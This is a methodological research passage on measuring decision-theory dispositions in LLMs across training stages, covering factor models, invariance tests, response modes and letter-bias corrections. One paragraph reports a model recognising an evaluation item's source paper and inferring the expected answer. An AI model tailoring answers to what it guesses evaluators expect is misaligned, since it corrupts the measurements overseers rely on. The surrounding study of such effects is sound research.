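A researcher can also fine-tune one checkpoint on many small datasets and use the resulting variants as respondents. Differences among the variants will reflect differences among the datasets. If half of the datasets teach one-boxing, the training will make responses to the predictor items correlate, and the factor analysis will recover the experimenter's design. Training that rewards behaviour and never mentions the questionnaire, like Kimi's games against its copies, would make the test fairer. However, a base model fine-tuned this way is no longer strictly a base model.

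Persona prompts can produce covariance between items without any training. Suppose half the prompts tell a single checkpoint to answer as a causal decision theorist, which gives it an EDT rate of 0.1 on both items, and half tell it to answer as an evidential one, which gives 0.9. The covariance is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, four times that of the three checkpoints above. This covariance measures how well the model can predict what people with those views would answer. Loadings found with personas may differ from those found without them. When Plisiecki and colleagues asked their 50 models to answer as a typical human, loadings shrank more on items where the instruction reduced disagreement between models more, although the tendency was weak (a rank correlation of −0.22).

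Asking all 130 attitude questions in one conversation would make each conversation a respondent. The answers would then covary, because the earlier answers are in the model's context when it generates the later ones. Suppose the model gives the EDT answer to the first question half the time and gives the same answer to the second with probability 0.9. Both answers are EDT in 45% of conversations, compared with 25% if they were independent, so the covariance is 0.45 − 0.25 = 0.20. This covariance arises even if θ is the same in every conversation. Item response models assume local independence, meaning that answers are unrelated once θ is fixed, and a language model that tends to keep its answers consistent violates that assumption. Shuffling the questions spreads the effect over more pairs of items but doesn't remove it.

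Earlier answers in a conversation may also affect later ones more at some training stages than at others. In *Coopshift*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) had copies of each checkpoint play social dilemmas against one another for 200 rounds, showing them either the last two or the last forty rounds. The longer history lowered cooperation by an average of 1.2 percentage points in base models, 8.1 after SFT, and 10.9 after further training on preferences or rewards. This pattern may not hold for questionnaires, because a record of other players' moves differs from a list of one's own answers. If post-trained checkpoints do react more to their earlier answers, asking all the items in one conversation would produce stronger covariances after post-training, which a researcher could easily mistake for higher loadings.

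### Matched lineages

A matched lineage consists of the base, instruction-tuned and reasoning-trained versions of one model. Comparing them resembles a longitudinal study, which surveys the same people at several ages. The researcher calculates the change within each lineage and then averages the changes, so anything that stays constant in a lineage cancels out. If scores at two stages have the same variance σ² and correlate at r across N lineages, the average change has a variance of 2σ²(1 − r)/N, compared with 2σ²/N for N unrelated models at each stage. If r is 0.8, seven matched lineages give as precise an estimate of the average change as 35 unrelated models at each stage.

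*Coopshift* used seven lineages with three checkpoints each. In the six two-action games, every checkpoint played 68,000 rounds at each history length. The effect of a long history changed by −6.9 points on average from base to SFT, with a standard deviation of 7.3 across lineages. Because Liu and colleagues treated each lineage as one observation, the 95% interval for this change is wide, from about −13.7 to −0.2. The interval for the change from SFT to the final checkpoint runs from about −6.9 to 1.2, so the direction of that change is uncertain. Counting rounds as independent observations would have made both intervals far too narrow.

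A factor model for lineages must also let the unexplained part of an item's answer correlate across stages. If a base model has memorised a discussion of one question, it and its descendants will probably all answer that question oddly. If the factor model omits this correlation, it may attribute the resemblance to θ.

Few developers publish every checkpoint that such a study needs. Ettinger and colleagues note that Qwen 3 32B, a widely used open-weight model, has no released base version, so nobody can compare the two. By contrast, they released checkpoints from all stages of Olmo 3, and a December 2025 update completed the set of Base, Instruct and Think models at both 7 and 32 billion parameters. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) lists six public checkpoints for the newer Instella-MoE, from the end of pretraining to the finished Think model.

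| Family | Parameters | Base | Instruction-tuned | Reasoning-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 and 3.1 | 7 and 32 billion | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Instella-MoE | 16 billion | Yes | Only with reasoning | Yes |
| Tülu 3 | 8 billion | Llama 3.1 | Yes | No |
| SmolLM2 | 1.7 billion | Yes | Yes | No |
| Olmicro | 275 million to 2.7 billion | Yes | No | No |

Instella-MoE's instruction tuning already includes written reasoning, so the family has no checkpoint that is instruction-tuned without it. Olmo 3 has one, but its Instruct and Think models are separate branches rather than successive training stages.

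The choice of checkpoint within a stage can also matter. *Coopshift* followed one lineage, Nemotron-Cascade, through seven stages. A late round of reinforcement learning on instruction-following raised cooperation again, although a long history still lowered it more than it did in the base model. A study that used a single "post-trained" checkpoint would have reached different conclusions about cooperation depending on whether the checkpoint came from before or after that round.

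Pairs of a base model and a post-trained version are much easier to find. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, assembled 120 of them from 23 families and compared how well each model's answer probabilities predicted human choices in four types of game. They kept 235 of 480 possible comparisons, excluding those in which either model put less than 80% of its probability on the permitted answers or neither model predicted the human choices even moderately well. An attitude questionnaire has no human choices to predict, but it would need a rule like the 80% one. That rule would bias the sample towards base models that are already best at answering questions in a set format.

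Checkpoints from within pretraining are more plentiful still. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) used about 20 from each of nine models in the OLMo, Pythia and LLM360 families, and Olmicro includes 1,707. These are successive states of a few training runs, so Olmicro is closer to five respondents than to 1,707. Any two items whose answers drift during training will covary across checkpoints, whatever the reason for the drift. Weak performance is a further problem in older families. According to Ai2, the largest Pythia model scores around chance on the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU, so its answers about decision theory might be little more than noise.

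### Models with common ancestors

Standard factor models assume that respondents are independent, but language models often share a base model, training data or a teacher. Liu, Ranjan and colleagues pretrained Instella-MoE from random weights on their own mixture of 7.1 trillion tokens, then used Olmo 3's data for mid-training, DPO, reinforcement learning and most of the first round of SFT. In each DPO pair, the preferred answer came from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. Training one model on another's answers is a form of distillation, which can pass on opinions as well as skills. If Qwen3-32B's reasoning leans towards one-boxing, both Olmo 3 Think and Instella-MoE Think may have picked up that leaning.

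The dependence between Instella-MoE and Olmo 3 also grows with training, because Instella-MoE reuses more of Olmo 3's material at each stage after pretraining. The post-trained models could therefore resemble each other more than their base models do. That would reduce the variance of θ at the later stages, which an invariance test can allow for, but it would also leave less independent evidence.

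Survey statisticians treat n respondents in groups of size m, whose members correlate at ρ, as equivalent to about n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent respondents. With 120 pairs in 23 families, m averages 5.2. If ρ were 0.5, the pairs would be equivalent to about 39 independent ones, and as ρ approaches 1 the number falls to 23. Unequal family sizes reduce it further. Qwen models alone supplied 97 of the 235 valid comparisons that Shapira and colleagues made.

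Models from the same developer can still answer differently. Plisiecki and colleagues scored each of their models on the main dimension of its questionnaire answers, and the scores ranged from −10.3 to 8.1. GPT-5.4 scored 1.4 and GPT-5.4-Pro −10.3, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro −7.5. Researchers should therefore estimate ρ from the data and group models by known ancestry rather than by company.

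### Too many items for too few models

A factor analysis of DTBench's 130 attitude items uses the correlations for all 8,385 pairs of items, which are very imprecise when the sample contains few models. If two items correlate at 0.3 in a sample of seven independent models, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.59 to 0.86. With 23 models it runs from −0.13 to 0.63, and with 102 from 0.11 to 0.47.

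Missing answers can shrink the sample further. If each of 130 answers has an independent 1% chance of being unusable, only 27% of models will complete the questionnaire. Plisiecki and colleagues kept only complete sets of answers when they estimated the loadings, which left just two of the 50 models for one questionnaire about coping with stress. Where items outnumbered complete sets, they replaced factor analysis with principal component analysis, which summarises all the variation in the answers, including noise. This is reasonable for exploration, but it doesn't separate an item's loading from its noise, as an invariance test must.

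The simplest remedy is a short form of the questionnaire. Twelve items form only 66 pairs, and a model with one loading and one threshold per item has 24 item parameters at each stage instead of 260. The researcher can choose the items in advance to cover predictors, copies and abstract questions, and leave out confounded ones.

Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, show how well short forms can work for capability items. Their method, Fluid Benchmarking, uses the same two-parameter formula as the anxiety example, with ability in place of anxiety. They estimated a loading and a threshold for every question in six benchmarks from the results of 102 models. They then tested between 61 and 94 pretraining checkpoints from each of six other models, always choosing the next question to be as informative as possible. An item's information is

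I(θ) = a²P(1 − P)

where P is the probability of a correct answer. It is highest when θ equals the threshold and P is one half. For an item with a = 1, the information is 0.25 at that point and only 0.045 three units away. To check validity, Hofmann and colleagues compared each checkpoint's predicted rank on one benchmark with its rank on another that tests the same ability. With ten random questions and ordinary accuracy scores, the ranks differed by 20.0 places on average. Ten chosen questions reduced this to 10.1, nearly as good as the 9.1 that 500 random questions achieved.

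These results are encouraging for measuring θ, but the method assumes invariance instead of testing it. It applies loadings and thresholds from finished models, unchanged, to half-trained ones. The good predictions suggest that this does little harm for factual and reasoning questions during pretraining. Hofmann and colleagues excluded post-trained models from the fit. They think the method could also be useful after pretraining, but a decision-theory study would have to test whether item parameters stay the same between pretraining and post-training. Adaptive selection is also a poor basis for such a test, because weak and strong checkpoints end up answering different questions, and a short form for invariance testing has to give every respondent the same items.

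Hofmann and colleagues also warn that the parameters need regular updating. If no model in the original sample answers a question correctly, researchers cannot estimate its difficulty from the data. Attitude items have the same problem when everyone agrees. All seven models in the informal trial took one box with the standard prizes, so a researcher can learn only that the threshold lies somewhere below all seven.

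Hierarchical priors, which Hofmann and colleagues used for all their parameters, make better use of a small sample. The researcher assumes that the items' loadings come from a common distribution and estimates its average and spread along with the other parameters. Suppose the average loading is 1.2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and one item's loading, estimated from the few models available, is 3.0 with a standard error of 1. The item's data get a weight of 0.5² / (0.5² + 1²) = 0.2, so the estimate becomes 1.2 + 0.2 × 1.8 = 1.56. This prevents a few odd answers from producing an absurd loading. But a similar prior on the difference between stages pulls that difference towards zero, and with little data the items will look invariant even if they are not. A researcher who uses such a prior should repeat the analysis with a much wider one and report both results.

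Family random effects account for the dependence between models in the same family. In *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025) analysed 285 models from 170 families on 12 benchmarks. They treated each of a model's skills as a value shared by its family plus an amount that depends on its number of parameters and training tokens. They proved that the estimates approach the true values as the number of families grows, even if each family stays small. The proof does not cover adding more models from the same few families.

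Cai and colleagues counted a base model and its fine-tuned version as different families, because the effects of fine-tuning are hard to predict. That suits their purpose but throws away the matching between stages. A decision-theory study could keep it by writing the disposition of lineage f at stage s as

θ_fs = μ_s + α_f + u_fs

Here μ_s is the average at that stage, α_f is the lineage's lasting tendency, and u_fs is the part specific to that checkpoint. Lineages with a common base model could share a further term. Distillation is harder to represent this way, since Instella-MoE has one set of ancestors for its pretraining and another for its preferences. Cai and colleagues assume that families are independent. A practical way to check this assumption is to remove one of two closely linked families and see whether the results change.

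Both item response studies measured capability, and each had over a hundred models. For attitude items, comparing base and instruction-tuned checkpoints looks feasible with about a dozen items and 20 or more model families, though it would detect only large differences in loadings. Only a handful of lineages also include a reasoning-trained stage, and several of those share training data. Researchers could create more lineages by giving several open base models the same published post-training, once with written reasoning and once without. These lineages would have a known ancestry, but they would show what one recipe does to different base models, not what reasoning training does in general.

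## Giving the same items to base, instruction-tuned and reasoning-trained checkpoints

Base, instruction-tuned and reasoning-trained models do different things with the same text, so giving every checkpoint exactly the same prompt may not be the fairest way to administer the short form of the questionnaire.

### Continuing a text and answering a question

When the envelope item is followed by "Answer:", a base model might continue with the letter that a sincere respondent would give. But Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning*, point out that good textbooks also print wrong answers to discuss them. The model might therefore write "C" and then explain why C is a mistake, or it might treat the whole item as material for a further question. A program that records only the first letter would count either continuation as a choice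 to take only the note.

Chan and colleagues gave 13 base models 7,600 short arguments such as "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Ann had lunch. Therefore", along with 7,600 altered versions in which the second sentence was "Sam made dinner". The original implies that Sam made dinner, but the altered version doesn't imply anything about whether Ann had lunch. Most of the models usually completed both versions with whichever clause the prompt had not repeated. A habit like this lowers the score on a capability item, so the researcher can notice a problem, but a base model that answered an attitude item by following a pattern in the wording would appear to have an opinion.

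Instruction tuning trains the model on example dialogues, in which a chat template marks where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. Only the response tokens count towards the training signal, and developers select responses that carry out the instruction, so text after the assistant marker is much more likely to be an attempt at an answer. The contrast is weaker for base models that have already seen instruction data, such as Olmo 3's. Chan and colleagues accept this, but reply that pretraining text still includes flawed answers, which developers try to keep out of post-training data.

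A plain prompt lacks the chat-format markers that the instruction-tuned model saw in training, so its format is unfamiliar to that model. If the prompt requires an answer letter immediately, it also suits the reasoning-trained model poorly, because that model was trained to write a long deliberation first.

### Four ways of getting an answer

The quickest response mode is to read next-token probabilities. The researcher runs the prompt through the model once, looks up the probability of each option letter as the next token, and rescales these probabilities to add up to one. The researcher can do this with any open-weight checkpoint, and the results have no sampling error. But rescaling hides how much probability went to other tokens. If a base model gives the EDT letter 6% and the CDT letter 4%, its EDT rate becomes 60%, even though the two letters together received only 10% of the probability.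 Setting a minimum for that total, such as the 80% that Shapira and colleagues required, would exclude this answer. Letter probabilities can also mislead after post-training. If a model would normally begin its reply with "I would take", the letter probabilities describe a kind of answer it hardly ever gives.

Scoring full answer texts does without the letters. The researcher calculates how probable each complete answer is as a continuation of the prompt:

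log P(answer | prompt) = Σₜ log P(wₜ | prompt, w₁ … wₜ₋₁)

Here wₜ is the answer's t-th token. Longer answers tend to score lower because each extra token multiplies the total by another probability below one. If every token has a probability of 0.5, a three-token answer scores 0.125 and a five-token answer 0.031, so the shorter answer is four times as probable purely because of its length. Dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens removes the difference in this example, but it can favour long answers with predictable endings. Writing options of equal length is a simpler precaution.

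Scoring answer letters instead of full answer texts can change how large the difference between models appears. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) compared base models from before and after November 2023, adjusting for the computation used in pretraining. When they scored full texts, the newer models led by 0.1 percentage points on ARC, a set of school-level questions, and by 1.2 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. When they listed the same answers as lettered options, the newer models led by 12.0 and 11.4 points. The newer models were apparently better at multiple choice rather than more knowledgeable. Instruction tuning can also provide practice with multiple choice, so letter probabilities could exaggerate the difference between a base model and its instruction-tuned version.

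A short written answer is closer to how people use these models. The model writes a few words, and a program or a second model sorts them into EDT, CDT or neither. The researcher repeats this until the estimated rate of each answer is precise enough. Refusals need their own category. A checkpoint with 30 EDT answers, 20 CDT answers and 50 refusals has an EDT rate of 60% if the researcher drops the refusals and 30% if the researcher counts them. A base model may not reply in a usable form. Adding worked examples to the prompt can help, but Chan and colleagues warn that the model may copy the examples' format or give each answer as often as the examples do.

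When a model reasons before answering, the probability of an answer is an average over every piece of reasoning r that it might write:

P(answer | prompt) = Σᵣ P(r | prompt) · P(answer | prompt, r)

This sum has too many terms to calculate, so the researcher has to sample complete responses. Reading the letter probabilities after one piece of reasoning is not a substitute, because the reasoning has usually determined the answer by then. A length limit can also bias the result. If responses that consider both theories tend to be the longest, a strict limit will remove more of them than of the others.

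Reasoning can change a model's answers even when its weights stay the same. Anthropic found that EDT agreement rose with computation by running each model at several settings of an effort parameter, which controls how much computation the model spends on a reply. So a study that collected short answers from an instruction-tuned checkpoint and long deliberations from a reasoning-trained one could find a rise in EDT agreement even if the disposition had stayed the same.

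Longer reasoning also gives a model more opportunity to recognise a question. In the transcript about the letter and the scandal, Claude Mythos 5 identified the paper the problem came from, recalled which answer the paper defends, and inferred that this was the expected answer. Anthropic acknowledges that awareness of being evaluated may have influenced the model's choice. At the highest effort setting, most of the model's transcripts mentioned functional decision theory.

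### Correcting for option order

A model may prefer a letter whatever it stands for. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues note that small models have a particularly strong preference for A. The usual correction is to ask each question in both orders and average the results:

p(EDT) = ½ [P(A | the EDT answer is A) + P(B | the EDT answer is B)]

Suppose a base model favors neither answer to the envelope item on its content but picks the letter A 80% of the time. Its EDT rate is 80% when A is the EDT answer and 20% when B is. Averaging the two rates gives 50%, which removes the effect of its preference for A. An item with three options needs at least three orders, so that each option appears once under each letter.

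Averaging over both answer orders does not fully correct for a letter preference when a model leans towards one answer. Suppose two checkpoints would both give the EDT answer 73% of the time (log-odds of 1) if they had no letter preference, but one has a preference for A that adds 2 to the log-odds of that letter. That checkpoint gives the EDT answer 95% of the time when it is labelled A (log-odds of 3) and 27% of the time when it is labelled B (log-odds of −1), for an average of 61%. The two checkpoints have the same disposition, but their scores differ by 12 percentage points. On an item with log-odds of −1, the scores would be 27% and 39%. A letter preference pulls averages towards 50%, which looks like a lower loading in an invariance test.

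Averaging the log-odds instead gives (3 − 1)/2 = 1, the correct value. This works well with next-token probabilities, but the log-odds are infinite if all the sampled answers agree. With written answers, it is better to estimate the letter preference as part of the item response model:

log-odds of A = δₛ + z · a(θ − b)

Here δₛ is the preference for A at stage s, and z is 1 when A is the EDT answer and −1 when B is. This assumes the preference is the same for every item, which the researcher can check by letting it vary across items.

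### Base and instruction-tuned models under one protocol

In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) compared four base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Because base models cannot reliably write out a rating, they gave both versions the same plain prompt, without a chat template, then read the next-token probabilities of the numbered options and averaged them over both orders of the options. Using the same format for both versions avoids the change that complicated the comparison by Plisiecki and colleagues. The items came from a 40-item questionnaire about ten values, such as power and benevolence, and a 44-item personality inventory.

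Scores for benevolence, universalism and agreeableness rose after instruction tuning in 11 of 12 comparisons, by an average of 0.88 points on five- or six-point scales. Song and colleagues then used full-text scoring to measure the probability each model assigned to prewritten replies to real users' questions. An earlier study with human raters had linked these replies to the same values and traits. On this measure, the three scores rose in seven comparisons and fell in five, with an average change of zero.

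Instruction tuning did affect the full-text scores. Across all ten values, the changes were similar in the four pairs of models, with an average cosine similarity of 0.78 (1 means the same pattern of change and 0 means no relation). But they did not match the changes in the questionnaire scores (average similarity −0.10). The two measures differ in content as well as response mode, so response mode may not explain the whole disagreement. Still, a researcher who had used only the questionnaire would have concluded that instruction tuning made the models more prosocial, which the full-text scores do not support.

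Some of the change may have come from the models recognising what the questions were about. Song and colleagues rewrote the items to make their subject less obvious. For example, an item about wanting to be rich became a description of someone who wants their bank balance to grow every year. In the original values items, the value an item measured explained 42% of the variation in scores before instruction tuning and 61% after. In the rewritten items, it explained 45% both before and after. Four pairs are too few for a firm conclusion, and the personality inventory did not show a consistent pattern. But a decision-theory item that mentions Newcomb or EDT is at least as easy to recognise as the original values items, so a study should include disguised versions of its items.

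Song and colleagues also checked how well the constrained protocol matched ordinary free-form answers from the instruction-tuned models. They correlated the rankings of the ten values under the two methods:

| Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.74 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.88 |
| Gemma3-27B | 0.98 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.54 |

With ten values, a correlation of 0.98 means a value's rank typically differs by about half a place between the methods, while 0.54 means a difference of nearly three places. The constrained protocol was therefore a good substitute for free-form answers in one model and a poor one in another. Even a perfect correlation would not justify comparing averages, because shifting all the scores equally leaves the correlation unchanged. This check was not possible for the base versions because they could not reliably give free-form answers.

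### How much the rest of the prompt matters

In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) measured how much answers depend on prompt details that should make no difference. They had 13 instruction-tuned models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters answer two personality questionnaires as five different people, with reasoning switched off. For each person and item, they combined five wordings of the person's description, five task instructions, five wordings of the item and five sets of option symbols, such as letters and Roman numerals. This made 625 prompts for each pairing of person and item, or 3,125 per item across the five people.

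Only the identity of the person should affect the answers, so the researchers treated the effects of the other four components as artefacts. They measured each difference between two answer distributions by how many steps of the scale the probability would have to move to turn one into the other. Two prompts that meant the same thing differed by about half a step to a full step on average, on a five-point scale. The researchers then calculated what share of the explained variation (R²) came from artefacts:

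artefact share = R²(artefacts) / [R²(artefacts) + R²(person)]

This share was above 50% for most models and most items. The person mattered more in larger models, but the share was still above 50% for some items even at 14 billion parameters.

In most of the models, changing the task instruction or the option symbols shifted the answers more than rewording the item or the description did. Testing a decision-theory questionnaire only by paraphrasing its items would therefore miss the larger artefacts. Answers can also be stable because a model fails to process the changes, which is why the smallest Llama model hardly reacted to some of them. Answers still varied widely in two Qwen3 models that followed the answer format well, putting less than 2.2% of their probability on tokens other than the options, compared with 10% to 15% for most models.

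These figures may not apply to larger models or to written answers, and the descriptions may have said too little about some of the traits. Schwager and colleagues also did not vary the order of the options, which could add to the artefacts. A study of checkpoints could use their calculation, with training stages replacing the five people. If the task instruction explained more variation than the training stage, a difference between stages found with a single instruction would mean little.

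### A crossed design

A researcher can separate the effects of response mode and training stage by testing each checkpoint in every mode that it can handle.

| Response mode | Base | Instruction-tuned | Reasoning-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter probabilities, plain prompt | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Full-text scoring, plain prompt | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Letter probabilities, chat format | No | Yes | If reasoning can be switched off |
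| Short written answer, chat format | No | Yes | If reasoning can be switched off |
| Answer after reasoning, chat format | No | If asked to reason | Yes |

The three empty cells all belong to the base model. A researcher can type the chat markers into its prompt, but to a model that never trained on them, they don't signal that an answer should follow. Worked examples might get it to write short answers or even to reason in a plain format. Prompting with examples would be an additional mode, and the later checkpoints would need the same examples.

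Some cells contain weaker data than others. Qwen3 has a setting that switches reasoning off, but with a model that lacks one, the researcher may have to insert an empty reasoning section, which could be as unfamiliar to the model as a plain prompt. An instruction-tuned model that reasons on request will probably write less than a reasoning-trained one, so the researcher should record both the answer and the length of the reasoning.

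The following invented EDT rates, in per cent, show what the design can reveal:

| Response mode | Base | Instruction-tuned | Reasoning-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter probabilities, plain prompt | 50 | 52 | 54 |
| Short written answer | – | 60 | 62 |
| Answer after reasoning | – | 73 | 75 |

Suppose the researcher had tested each checkpoint only in its most natural mode, using letter probabilities for the base model, short answers for the instruction-tuned model and reasoning for the reasoning-trained model. The rates would have been 50%, 60% and 75%, an apparent rise of 25 points. With letter probabilities for all three checkpoints, the rise is only 4 points. The other 21 points come from the change of mode, 8 from switching to short answers and 13 from adding reasoning.

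The general form, for stage s and mode m, is

Yₛₘ = μ + Sₛ + Mₘ + Iₛₘ

where Y is the EDT rate, μ is a baseline, S is the effect of the stage, M is the effect of the mode and I is their interaction. The invented rates have no interaction, because each stage makes the same difference in every mode. Now suppose that the instruction-tuned checkpoint had scored 60% after reasoning instead of 73%. Reasoning training would then have raised the rate by 2 points in two of the modes and by 15 in the third. The average of these would describe none of the modes well. Such a result would suggest that training had changed how the model deliberates about these problems but not its immediate answers.

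No statistical method can estimate the interaction for an empty cell. The figure of 8 points for short answers comes from the two later stages, so applying it to the base model assumes that it holds there too. For the same reason, a researcher testing invariance can compare an item's loading and threshold across all three stages only in the two plain-prompt modes.

Each cell should also contain several versions of the prompt, so that the researcher can check whether a difference between stages has the same direction under most of the task instructions. Twelve items with five task instructions, two sets of option symbols and two orders make 240 prompts per cell. Filling the 12 available cells for one lineage would take at most 2,880 prompts before repeated sampling, which is feasible for small open models.

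### Giving every checkpoint the same task training

Another approach is to remove differences in familiarity before the test. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared 56 base models on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems. After an adjustment for pretraining computation, the newer models led by 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Both leads shrank to half a point, too small to be statistically significant.

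As a test of the method, fine-tuning copies of the older models on the task gave them leads over the originals much like those of the newer models. Training both groups further on the same data removed these leads. The training questions only had to resemble the test in form, since the multiple-choice data for MMLU also removed the newer models' lead on the lettered versions of ARC and HellaSwag. A decision-theory study could therefore train its checkpoints on questions about unrelated subjects, with the correct answers spread evenly over the letters. This might also get base models to give usable short answers.

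*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) extended this approach to reasoning-trained models. It used reinforcement learning first on a single question with a known answer, to teach the model the format, and then on the benchmark's own questions, rewarding each attempt that matched the model's most common answer to that question. According to published scores, fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B led their base model by an average of 27 points on mathematics. After all the models had received this training, the lead almost vanished. However, a version trained on the outputs of the stronger model DeepSeek-R1 kept a consistent advantage.

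The majority reward would be a mistake on attitude items. If a checkpoint gave the EDT answer in 60% of its attempts, that answer would usually earn the reward, so training would push the rate towards 100%. Training would likewise push a checkpoint that started at 40% towards 0%.

Even training on unrelated questions may alter the disposition the researcher wants to measure. In the Kimi experiment, rewards for playing a game changed the model's stated opinions. Practice with exam questions might also lead a model to look for the expected answer to Newcomb's problem. This matters less for a capability, because it is reasonable to measure what a model can do after some practice, whereas a disposition is supposed to belong to the checkpoint as it was before the study. The choice of training data matters too. When Wang and Heckel fine-tuned one base model on 1,000 examples from each of several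 reasoning datasets, its accuracy on a mathematics test varied by more than 16 percentage points between datasets, and nobody has shown that attitudes are less sensitive.

The instruction-tuned checkpoint can serve as a control because it can already answer in the multiple-choice format. If its EDT rate changes after the extra training, the training has probably done more than teach the format. For the base model, the researcher can compare full-text scores from before and after the training, since these depend less on skill at multiple choice. If the full-text scores stay the same while the letter probabilities change, the training has probably affected only how the model handles the format. Repeating the procedure with two or three datasets would show whether the difference between stages depends on the choice of data.

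## Configural invariance: whether the answers form one dimension at every stage

Averaging a checkpoint's answers to twelve attitude items gives a meaningful EDT score only if the items measure one disposition. Suppose a base checkpoint gives the EDT answer half the time on every item, while its instruction-tuned version always gives it on six items and never on the other six. Both score 50%, but the instruction-tuned version has strong, opposite tendencies on the two sets of items.

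In the simplest case of configural invariance for a decision-theory questionnaire, a single factor running from CDT to EDT underlies all twelve items in all three groups. Nobody appears to have published a factor analysis that tests this, so the evidence on models comes from questionnaires about personality, work and values, and from a study of sycophancy.

### A factor model for binary answers

The model for numerical scales, X = α + λθ + ε, does not suit an answer that is either EDT or CDT. Psychometricians get around this by assuming that a continuous, unobserved leaning y* lies behind each answer:

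y*ᵢⱼ = λᵢθⱼ + εᵢⱼ

Checkpoint j gives the EDT answer to item i when y*ᵢⱼ is above a cut-off τᵢ. If θ and y* both have a variance of 1, the loading λᵢ is the correlation between the disposition and the leaning on that item. This model is almost the same as the one in the formula for the anxiety item, with a ≈ 1.7λ/√(1 − λ²) and b = τ/λ. A loading of 0.7 and a cut-off of 0.35 correspond to a = 1.7 and b = 0.5.

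With one factor, the leanings on items i and k correlate at λᵢλₖ. Researchers estimate these "tetrachoric" correlations from how often respondents give each combination of answers. Correlating the answers directly can be misleading. If 90% of checkpoints give the EDT answer to one item and 50% give it to another, the answers can't correlate above 0.33, even if every checkpoint that gives it on the second item also gives it on the first. Items with similar rates of EDT answers would then tend to correlate most strongly, and a factor analysis could produce a factor that reflects those rates rather than a disposition.

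When researchers sample each checkpoint many times, they have an EDT rate for every item instead of a single answer. The log-odds of that rate can then take the place of y*:

log-oddsᵢⱼ = aᵢ(θⱼ − bᵢ) + cᵢηⱼ + uᵢⱼ

Here η is a possible second factor, cᵢ is the item's loading on it, and uᵢⱼ is the part specific to one checkpoint's answers to one item. In a one-factor questionnaire, every cᵢ is zero. Configural invariance requires only that the same loadings be zero at every stage, so the sizes of the others may differ between stages.

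### Choosing the number of factors

The correlations between items can show whether a single factor is plausible. If one factor underlies four items with loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, items 1 and 2 should correlate at 0.56 and items 3 and 4 at 0.30. The product of these two correlations is 0.168. Pairing item 1 with 3 and item 2 with 4 gives the same product, 0.48 × 0.35 = 0.168. If items 3 and 4 instead correlate at 0.60 because both involve copies, the first product doubles to 0.336 and one factor cannot explain all the correlations.

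If every checkpoint gives the same answer to an item, that item's correlations with other items are undefined. Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, collected about 400 sets of answers from each of three GPT models. One version of GPT-4 gave the same answer to some items every time, so they had to leave that version out of the factor analysis.

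Researchers often choose the number of factors using eigenvalues, which measure how much of the items' total variation each successive factor could account for. If twelve items all correlate at 0.3, the largest eigenvalue is 1 + 11 × 0.3 = 4.3. Parallel analysis compares the eigenvalues with those from random data of the same size. With 20 models and twelve unrelated items, the largest eigenvalue is typically above 2.5 by chance, so a general factor with an eigenvalue of 4.3 would probably be detected. A second factor that affects only three items, which correlate at 0.3 with each other and at zero with the rest, has an eigenvalue of 1.6 and would be too small to distinguish from noise.

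Parallel analysis can also find too many factors. Contreras gave 240 self-description items to 25 models, and parallel analysis extracted 19 small factors that he attributed to the method of measurement. He compared solutions with five to nine factors for fit, replicability and ease of interpretation, and kept five. To check that they replicated, he used Tucker's congruence coefficient, which compares two sets of loadings:

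φ = Σλᵢλ′ᵢ / √(Σλᵢ² · Σλ′ᵢ²)

A congruence of 1 means that the loadings have the same pattern. All five factors had a congruence of at least 0.957 between the two halves of the runs. Both halves came from the same 25 models, so this mainly shows that there were enough runs to average out the noise in the answers. Dropping each developer's models in turn was a harder test. Most factors barely changed, but the congruence for verbosity fell to 0.611 without OpenAI's four models.

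High congruence can also arise by chance, especially when all the loadings are positive. Loadings of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 have a congruence of 0.67 with the same numbers in reverse order, although the strongest item in one set is the weakest in the other. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) calculated a chance baseline for 37 models acting as survey respondents. On a questionnaire about work performance, their average congruence with human loadings was 0.83, against 0.37 by chance. On one about engagement at work, it was 0.86, against 0.76 by chance, and only 27 of the 37 models significantly exceeded chance. A one-factor decision-theory questionnaire would have the same problem, so congruence between stages needs a chance baseline too.

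When there are few models, specifying likely second factors in advance is better than searching for them. The researcher can write several items for each candidate factor and compare the fit of the one-factor and two-factor versions.

### Fitting each stage, then all stages together

The researcher next fits the chosen factor model to the answers from each training stage separately. With twelve items, a one-factor model has to reproduce 66 correlations using twelve loadings, which leaves 54 degrees of freedom, or ways in which the model can fail. Three items would be too few to test the model, because three loadings can reproduce almost any three positive correlations.

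The comparative fit index (CFI) measures how much better the model fits than one in which all the items are unrelated. It is 1 for a perfect fit, and many researchers look for at least 0.90 or 0.95. Contreras got only 0.646 for his five factors, even with a method that lets items load on several factors, and relied on replication instead to support them. Replication is reasonable support for describing broad tendencies, but it is a weaker basis for an invariance test, which assumes the factor model is correct and then compares its loadings.

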